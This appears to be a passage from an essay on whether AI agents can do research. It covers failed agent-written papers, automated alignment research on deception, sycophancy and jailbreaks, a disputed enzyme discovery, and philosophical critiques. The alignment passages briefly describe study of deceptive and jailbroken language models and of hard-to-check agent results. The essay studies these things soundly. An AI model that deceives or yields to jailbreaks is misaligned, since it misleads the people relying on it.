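The second was about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop when new data differ from the examples it was given, and the correct answers may not be available until much later. The agent had to design an alarm that uses a distinctive property of this type of network and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

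Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for graphics processors, and access to the web. Each agent could also hand work to other copies of the model, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The original authors helped set the budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at an approach.

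### What the agents tried

The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. Nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The experimenters stepped in to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

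The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. After five hours, it settled on the first because early results looked positive. It trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and studied how the weights changed. It hoped to show that these traits carried over to untrained behaviour, but dropped the claim when an early test showed no such effect. Later it compared its method with a competing method given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

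The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly using data it had artificially altered. It then decided to argue that no signal inside the network could give a better alarm than methods that ignore its internals. It never changed this plan, although it had more than a hundred hours left.

### Why the authors rejected the papers

| Criterion | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
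|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called the step from a few failed signals to the conclusion that none could work "a huge leap". Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is an even chance that one of its six approaches works. If its small experiments would detect a working approach only 40% of the time, and never give a false positive, then after six failures the chance that one of them works is still

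$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.375$$

With larger experiments that detect a working approach 95% of the time, the figure would fall to about 5%. These numbers are invented. Neither calculation covers approaches the agent hadn't thought of.

Nguyen added that, in his own experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the agent was probably right about those signals and wrong to generalize from them. The agent's paper also recommended an alarm based only on the network's output. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought earlier papers had described essentially the same method.

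David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, objected that the agent had picked the five traits by hand and that the results didn't extend to ten. He also criticized the paper's main measure, which counted words typical of each trait. The agent had trained the models on text full of such words, so a higher count might show only that the models had learned the vocabulary.

Both agents abandoned attractive claims when results went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either had hidden or misrepresented an experiment. But both also gave up promising hypotheses on weak evidence. This is nearly the opposite of the fault in the agent that submitted the isopropyl ester, which had kept a hypothesis despite strong evidence against it.

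### Reviews the agents couldn't use

The agents' own reviewers saw many of the same problems. One noted that a negative result for "six hand-designed statistics" didn't show that no signal could help. Another asked how a fixed list of words could tell verbosity from a change of topic. Over about fifteen rounds, the copies that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance.

The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think this happened partly because the reviews listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as roughly equal. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though the papers didn't meet the standards of the agents' own reviewers.

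This might mean that the model judges research better than it produces it, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Having the model review a mix of the agents' papers and good papers by people would show whether it can tell them apart.

### A second model and the limits of two cases

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, in case OpenClaw had limited the first agent. Whenever Sol stopped early, the software had another copy review the paper and then restarted the work. Sol improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Kirgis and colleagues again judged the experiments too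 small and found no new contribution. They report no grade from the original authors for this run.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. In a comment that he said he wouldn't put in a review, Africa wrote that the persona paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Part of that point was an automatic search for traits, which the agent's instructions hadn't mentioned. His formal objections don't depend on his own answer, though, and anyone could have noticed the problem with counting words.

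Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. This matters most for papers near the acceptance threshold, but the agents' papers were well below it.

A more serious gap is that no person attempted the same task. The original researchers had months, while the agents had six days and had to hand something in. A doctoral student under those conditions might also write a weak paper. Two failures by Opus 4.8 and one by Sol also don't show that later models will fail, especially given the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3.

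### When a benchmark judges the answer

Agents did much better on a project with a measurable target. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and used the scores to improve performance on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability.

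According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the work, the agents found fixes for all ten failures. The best methods were more than tricks for raising particular scores, because they also worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for methods. The results are expressed as the share of the gap between a model's starting score $s_0$ and a perfect score that a method closes:

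$$g = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

where $s_1$ is the score after training. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. If a model started at 60%, the agents' method would raise it to 94% and the people's to 68%.

This isn't a direct comparison of research ability. The people had up to eight hours each to develop a method in one shot, whereas the agents could test a method, see the score and try again. Suppose every new idea, whoever has it, has a 10% chance of working very well. One attempt then succeeds 10% of the time, but at least one of thirty succeeds

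$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

of the time. The benchmark makes this possible because it identifies the good idea among the thirty. The agents in the shadow evaluations could also try many things, but they had no score to tell them which direction was worth pursuing. To compare the researchers with the agents fairly, Chen and colleagues would have to let the researchers run as many tests.

Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The paper, also released as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), suggests that current agents may therefore not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be true of guidance about methods, but people had already provided the most important guidance by deciding which failures mattered and how to measure them.

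An earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a similar result. Their agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Kirgis and colleagues class this project, too, as research that software can score.

Success is harder to recognize without such a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many tasks in AI safety research have no clear standard of success, and that people find many of these hard to check. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could then produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor people notice. A benchmark removes only some of this risk, because people still have to judge whether a model that scores well on deception tests will be honest elsewhere.

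### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked the agents to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes. They narrowed about 3,500 candidates down to 20.

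One agent read some viral DNA near the gene for one of the enzymes and noticed a short sequence that repeated at regular intervals. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists now use to edit genes. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the instructions had suggested looking for unknown partner genes beside the enzymes but hadn't mentioned repeats, so the agent had found a smaller question of its own within the one it was given.

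However, people supplied more than the topic. They gave the agents five example enzymes, and the DNA sequences came from other people's work, as did the first evidence that the virus makes RNA from the repeats. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that another group had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria in 2022 without studying this system. Anthropic's scientists later made a new measurement by putting the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, and found that these made small RNA molecules too. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

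Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The enzyme was already known, so the dispute is mainly about the repeats and a partner protein. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had found both more than a year earlier, partly by analysing the same 2022 data. The group hadn't published these findings, but Mestre had shared drafts and other findings with Claude while using it for his work.

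Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them. Mestre accepts that he can't show Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he now thinks it more likely that the search had greater human guidance than the announcement suggests. The two groups may also have found the same thing independently, since they used some of the same public data.

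If the agent found the repeats independently, Mestre's account makes its judgement look better, because it picked out something that a specialist had considered worth years of study. If his findings reached the model, or if the scientists' instructions pointed towards the repeats, the case is much weaker evidence of good judgement. Anthropic's scientists didn't describe their exact prompts. Publishing them with the agents' full records would help outsiders judge how much direction the agents had, though it wouldn't show what was in the training data.

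Recognizing a promising pattern is also only the first step in judging its worth. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, said that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

### Working on someone else's question

People chose the topic in all these projects, but that doesn't distinguish the agents from researchers. Doctoral students and junior researchers often work on a question their supervisor chose, using data that other people collected.

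A good student also notices when the question needs to change. The TabPFN agent switched from asking how to build an alarm to asking whether the network's internals could help at all, but it lacked the evidence to answer the new question. The agent in the enzyme search, if it worked independently, did better than the TabPFN agent by following up a pattern nobody had asked about. So agents can already choose questions within a project, with mixed results.

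The agents in these experiments didn't choose their own projects, so the results can't show that agents are unable to. This ability would be hard to test, because the value of a question may take years to become clear and experts disagree about it in the meantime. Whether an agent can pick questions that turn out to be valuable is also separate from whether it could care about the answers.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, in September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern. By this it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities", though most researchers at a large company don't set its priorities either. People may still set them because OpenAI's agents choose badly, or because the company wants to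 keep control whatever the agents can do.

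## Goals, lasting learning and contact with the world

Richard Sutton thinks the trouble with language models starts long before anyone sets research priorities. In his view, a language model has no goals and learns nothing from its work. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made the case in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview. He returned to it with his former student Khurram Javed in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). The argument goes roughly like this:

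1. A language model learns to predict what a person would say. It doesn't learn to predict what will happen if it acts.
2. It has no goal concerning the world, so nothing makes one of its outputs right and another wrong.
3. It doesn't change when something unexpected happens, because its weights stay the same while people use it.
4. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent gains it by acting, seeing what happens and changing.
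5. So a language model lacks most of what intelligence is, and more training on human text won't supply it.

Sutton nevertheless told Sequoia that the models' command of language is a breakthrough, and he estimates that it makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

He and Javed also explain why no company could teach a model everything it needs to know before releasing it. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. On this view, every agent relies on rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to its own circumstances, such as the wear in one robot's motors or the tastes of one client.

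In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe the agent they would build instead. It would have one long stream of experience rather than short conversations, and it would act through instruments and machines as well as text. Its rewards would come from measured effects, such as the strength of a new material, because an expert judging ideas in advance may reject one that works. It would also learn its own ways of reasoning. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and that people got past such ideas by testing them. That is a good reason to let an agent run experiments, but it doesn't count against language models in particular, since a person educated 5,000 years ago would have started with the same ideas.

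### Goals and consequences in training

Sutton's description fits the first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue human text. It fits reinforcement learning less well. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. In the version that Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) use in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, the attempt's score is its reward minus the average over all $k$ attempts:

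$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed ones less so. People don't need to have written the successful attempts, and the reward makes some actions right and others wrong.

When Patel raised mathematics contests, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He replied that the physical world is different because an agent has to learn what its actions will do. But this training isn't limited to mathematics. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, it raised an agent's success rate at measuring temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory from 15.6% to 31.8%. The laboratory was still a program that people had written. Patel concedes this point to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton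 interview*, where he calls such environments "human furnished playgrounds".

Sutton told Patel that the reward an agent pursues is arbitrary, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. By that standard, the cost per gram of protein would also do, and Sutton can't object that people chose the goal. The cost is also the sort of measured effect that Silver and Sutton want, although in the Ginkgo project GPT-5 received it as text in its context, and it didn't change the model's weights.

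He is on firmer ground about prediction. An agent that understands its surroundings should be able to estimate

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t)$$

the probability of each possible observation, given its history and the action it is about to take. Tool results are text, so a language model can assign them probabilities. But reinforcement learning with tools usually leaves the tool's own tokens out of the update. The model learns which actions paid off, and only indirectly what the tool would return. Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest remedy, training on everything the agent observes, works badly.

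Agents can still make predictions and act on them, as GPT-5.5 did in *EvoSCM* when it revised the causal models whose predictions had failed. Sutton told Patel that models "will not make any changes" based on what happens. This is true of most models if only changes to the weights count, but agents do change their plans in response to results.

### Context, notes and weights

Suppose an agent discovers that one laboratory's plate reader gives readings 5% too high. It can correct every later reading in the same run.

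To use the discovery in later runs, the agent has to save a note. The note helps only if the scaffold puts it into the context at the right time and the model uses it. It can also contain only what the agent can put into words.

If developers instead trained the discovery into the weights, the agent would make the correction without any reminder. Weights can also hold skills that nobody can write down. But an update can spread too far. The agent might then expect every plate reader to read high, or it might get worse at an unrelated task.

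Javed argues that a model learns only when its weights change. He says that adding context changes the model's state, but the model had already learned how to respond to such states. He compares this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. A written note telling them to watch their feet would hardly have been enough. Sutton adds that a model forms new concepts during training, and that training should continue for as long as the model runs.

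Yet Silver and Sutton, in a footnote to the 2025 paper, count adapting "in-context based on feedback" as learning from experience. By that definition, many agents with frozen weights already learn. How far such learning can go is still disputed. GPT-6 Astra devised a new notation for each game in ARC-AGI-3 without changing its weights, which suggests that a frozen model can build some new concepts out of old ones. Nobody has shown that such a model could build all the concepts a new science needs.

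### How well agents keep what they learn

Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared the two ways of learning. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four settings: fixing a software library, working with files through apps, taking measurements in the simulated laboratory, and repairing database queries. The agent worked through each setting's tasks one after another, in five different orders. They scored it on its first attempts at each task, before it could learn from that task, so only lessons from earlier tasks could help.

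| What experience could change | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, through GRPO | 37.0% |
| Context, through records of earlier attempts | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Keeping old attempts in the context helped more than changing the weights. Changing the weights doesn't help in itself. A second way of updating them, which trained the agent to imitate a copy of itself that had seen a successful attempt or other feedback, lowered the average slightly, to 27.1%.

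The two kinds of learning also had different effects. When it could read old attempts, the agent stopped looking up things it already knew, such as how an app worked. But it also began to skip checks that each new task needed, and in the database setting it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. The final gain of 2.2 points is small compared with the variation between task orders, though adding GRPO raised the average with all four methods of choosing which attempts to keep. The study tested one small model on a few dozen tasks per setting, and a grader told it after every attempt whether it had succeeded, which rarely happens in research.

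*CLaaS* (2026), by contrast, updates a deployed model's weights from the feedback it receives, and replays past experience to use it more efficiently. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, updating the weights worked better than relying on context in a test of following instructions under adversarial conditions.

Training a model continually is difficult because new learning can overwrite old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on twenty facts, one after another, and checked whether they could still use the earlier ones. Sometimes a model no longer used a fact but its probabilities still showed a trace of it, so part of the problem may be retrieving knowledge rather than storing it.

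Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most barely change when a new example arrives, and continually adding random units so that the network doesn't run out of variety. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way, and he and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to try it.

Most agents in use rely on notes instead. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 such agents on 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It lists which later bug fixes matter, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check security and write warnings for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 jobs, even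 with feedback and a second try after a failure.

That score alone is weak evidence about learning, because an agent that fails one assignment never sees the later ones, which also count as failures. Counting only the assignments it reached, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later ones. Later assignments have more requirements, and only jobs that had gone well got that far, so these rates don't show how much its notes helped. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests the missing comparison, which is to run the same agent with its notes wiped before each job.

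Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured gains over the same system without its accumulated experience. They found that agents often drew too much from their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Leaving the history in the context worked better than using software designed to manage memories. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments.

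So Sutton is right that the lack of lasting learning is a serious weakness, but it doesn't separate every language model from researchers. Javed himself accepts that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, practises continual learning when it updates its models' weights from what users do. He objects that this is inefficient, because the lessons from each user get mixed with those from thousands of others.

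One advantage of notes over a researcher's memory is that they can be passed on more completely. *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, gave agents stores of lessons that a different model had built up.

### Imitation as a starting point

Patel's main reply is that learning from people and learning from experience aren't rivals. GRPO shows why. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

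$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

which is 56% for $p = 0.05$ but about 0.0016% for a one-in-a-million chance. A network that started with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would have nothing to learn from. Imitation gets it to the point where it sometimes succeeds.

Some tasks don't need this help. AlphaZero learned Go starting from random play, which worked because every game has a winner, however badly both sides play. Most experiments have no such guarantee. Silver and Sutton's own example of learning from experience, the mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more.

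Patel borrows an analogy that compares human text to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but a civilization could hardly have gone from water wheels to solar panels without burning any. Sutton agrees that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn for itself. He predicts that this will turn out badly because it has before, when researchers grew attached to the human knowledge and methods that scaled better overtook theirs. David Silver is acting on the same prediction. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce their firm's investment in his company, which plans not to train on human text at all. If it succeeds, it will show that imitation is unnecessary, but agents that started with imitation could still do research.

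Sutton takes infants and squirrels as his models, and says that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right, but a researcher has had twenty years of schooling and learned her methods partly by copying other people. Research works much like Arctic seal hunting, which Patel gives as an example of a skill with too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Each generation copies its elders and makes small changes.

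Patel does accept that Sutton has identified real gaps: models don't learn continually, they need far more examples than people do, and the supply of human data will run out.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Linguists and philosophers have also questioned whether a model's words mean anything to it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers alone on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies well enough to cut the cable and take one speaker's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with the sticks she has, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

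Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to convey with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system that has only the words cannot learn what speakers intend to convey.

Current models give sensible advice about bears, so failing to give useful answers is no longer a good test of whether a system lacks meaning. This doesn't refute the argument, since people have written a great deal about bears and the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

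Tool calls make more difference. Bender and Koller limit their claim to learning from text alone, and they discuss a case close to a tool call. They say a system that sees only program code can't learn what the code does. But some code comes with tests that state which output each input should produce, and they accept that a learner equipped to interpret these tests has partial grounding. An agent that runs the program and reads the output has more grounding than such a learner.

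A defender could answer that a tool result is just more text. If the octopus could work a crane on the island by telegraph, it would still receive only clicks. But the clicks would now depend on what the crane had touched, so the octopus could test its ideas by moving the crane. When it sent the word for "coconut", the crane would pick up a coconut. The defender might add that this link between words and objects belongs to whoever built the crane. But people didn't design their own eyes either, so it is hard to see why the octopus would have to make the link itself.

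### Belief, and who holds it

For Shanahan, belief requires the ability to revise one's views properly on evidence, which takes more than a link to the world. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he allows that talk of belief becomes more convincing when software lets a model check facts outside itself, provided that we attribute the belief to the whole system.

Agents meet this condition unevenly. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested updated probabilities almost perfectly when asked, but the agent that submitted the isopropyl ester had just acknowledged evidence against it. A laboratory instrument also suits the condition better than an encyclopedia does, because its readings depend on the sample, whereas an encyclopedia can contain an error that a person wrote.

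Shanahan would probably answer that the agent still lacks something. When Alice, his human example, looks up a fact, it does more than change which words she expects to come next, because what she believes affects how she lives. An agent's report can affect other people, but unlike a researcher's mistake, the agent's mistake has no consequences for the agent itself. This difference matters more to whether we should say that the agent believes its results than to whether the results are sound.

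### Action before words

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) explain understanding in living things through active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and acts either to make the predictions come true or to find out more. An animal's survival depends on predicting what its own movements will lead to. To the animal, a cup is something it can grasp and that will spill if tipped. In their account, understanding rests on this control, and words get their meaning from it later. Generative AI, by contrast, learns its model passively, from data that others collected.

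An agent with tools meets part of this condition, because it acts and its actions change what it observes next. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra also predicted the effects of its moves well enough to use fewer moves than people did. But such an agent learns words before it begins to act, and it has no body to keep alive.

Pezzulo and colleagues could answer that the order of learning matters, because a system that learned from text first may only be attaching actions to a model made of words. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein bears on this. They raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled another round in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. Only the one that walked learned to judge depth normally, which supports the case for action. But the passive kittens caught up within days once they could move freely, so acting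 late was enough for them. The experiment can't settle whether the same is true of language model agents. A better test would compare two agents given equal amounts of text and practice, one of which practised before learning from the text.

A thermostat in an incubator and a chemist can both keep a sample at 37°C, though only the chemist needs to stay alive. That need may explain why animals came to understand anything, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could produce understanding.

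### Notebooks as memory

Andy Clark, who also worked on that paper, is better known for a view that seems to favour agents. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Tetris players rotate a falling shape on the screen to see whether it fits, because this takes about 300 milliseconds, while rotating it in their minds takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers say that if the same process would count as thinking in the head, it should count as thinking on the screen.

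Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, much as other people recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. The notebook is always with him, he can use it easily, he trusts it without checking, and he endorsed what it says when he wrote it down.

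An agent's saved notes can meet these conditions if the scaffold always loads them. A web search usually doesn't, since the agent hasn't endorsed the pages beforehand, and Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail their conditions for most people too. Their view also suggests a reply to Sutton. Otto's brain no longer stores new addresses, but he still learns them if the notebook is part of his memory, and an agent could learn through its notes in the same way.

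Sutton could reply that a notebook holds facts and not skills. The patient known as H.M., who lost the ability to remember new events after brain surgery in 1953, shows that a person can acquire one without the other. He got better at tracing shapes in a mirror from one day to the next, though he didn't remember having practised. An agent with notes and frozen weights is in the opposite position, because it can keep a record of every session but doesn't become more skilled with practice.

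A critic could also say that Otto had a mind before he had a notebook, so the argument shows how an existing mind can grow, not how one could begin. Clark and Chalmers could answer that a process should be judged by the job it does. An agent's tools would then be part of its reasoning, but we still wouldn't know whether the agent has the kind of beliefs Otto has.

### Experiment as intervention

Ian Hacking was more interested in what experimenters do than in minds. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he argues that much of science consists of changing the world, and complains that philosophers had treated it as describing the world. He describes physicists who were looking for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They suspended a tiny ball of niobium and adjusted its charge by spraying it with electrons or their positive counterparts, positrons. Hacking thinks the best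 reason to believe in electrons is that people can use them to investigate something else. Similarly, he says people using microscopes learn to tell a real structure from a flaw in the image partly by interfering with the specimen, for example by injecting fluid into a cell and watching what happens.

A web search fails Hacking's condition because it doesn't change what the agent is studying. A command that makes a robot put DNA and lysate into a well meets the condition, even though the agent works through equipment and sends only text. The physicists also worked through equipment, and a person who runs the same robot from a keyboard also sends text.

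A defender of Hacking's view would want an agent to do more than issue a single command. Hacking thought most of an experimenter's work goes into getting equipment to run reliably and an effect to appear steadily enough to study, and that somebody who only reads the output has missed most of the experiment. Ginkgo's staff did nearly all of that work in the protein project. Agents already do much of it in computational research, as they did in the persona and TabPFN projects, because the apparatus there is software they can access.
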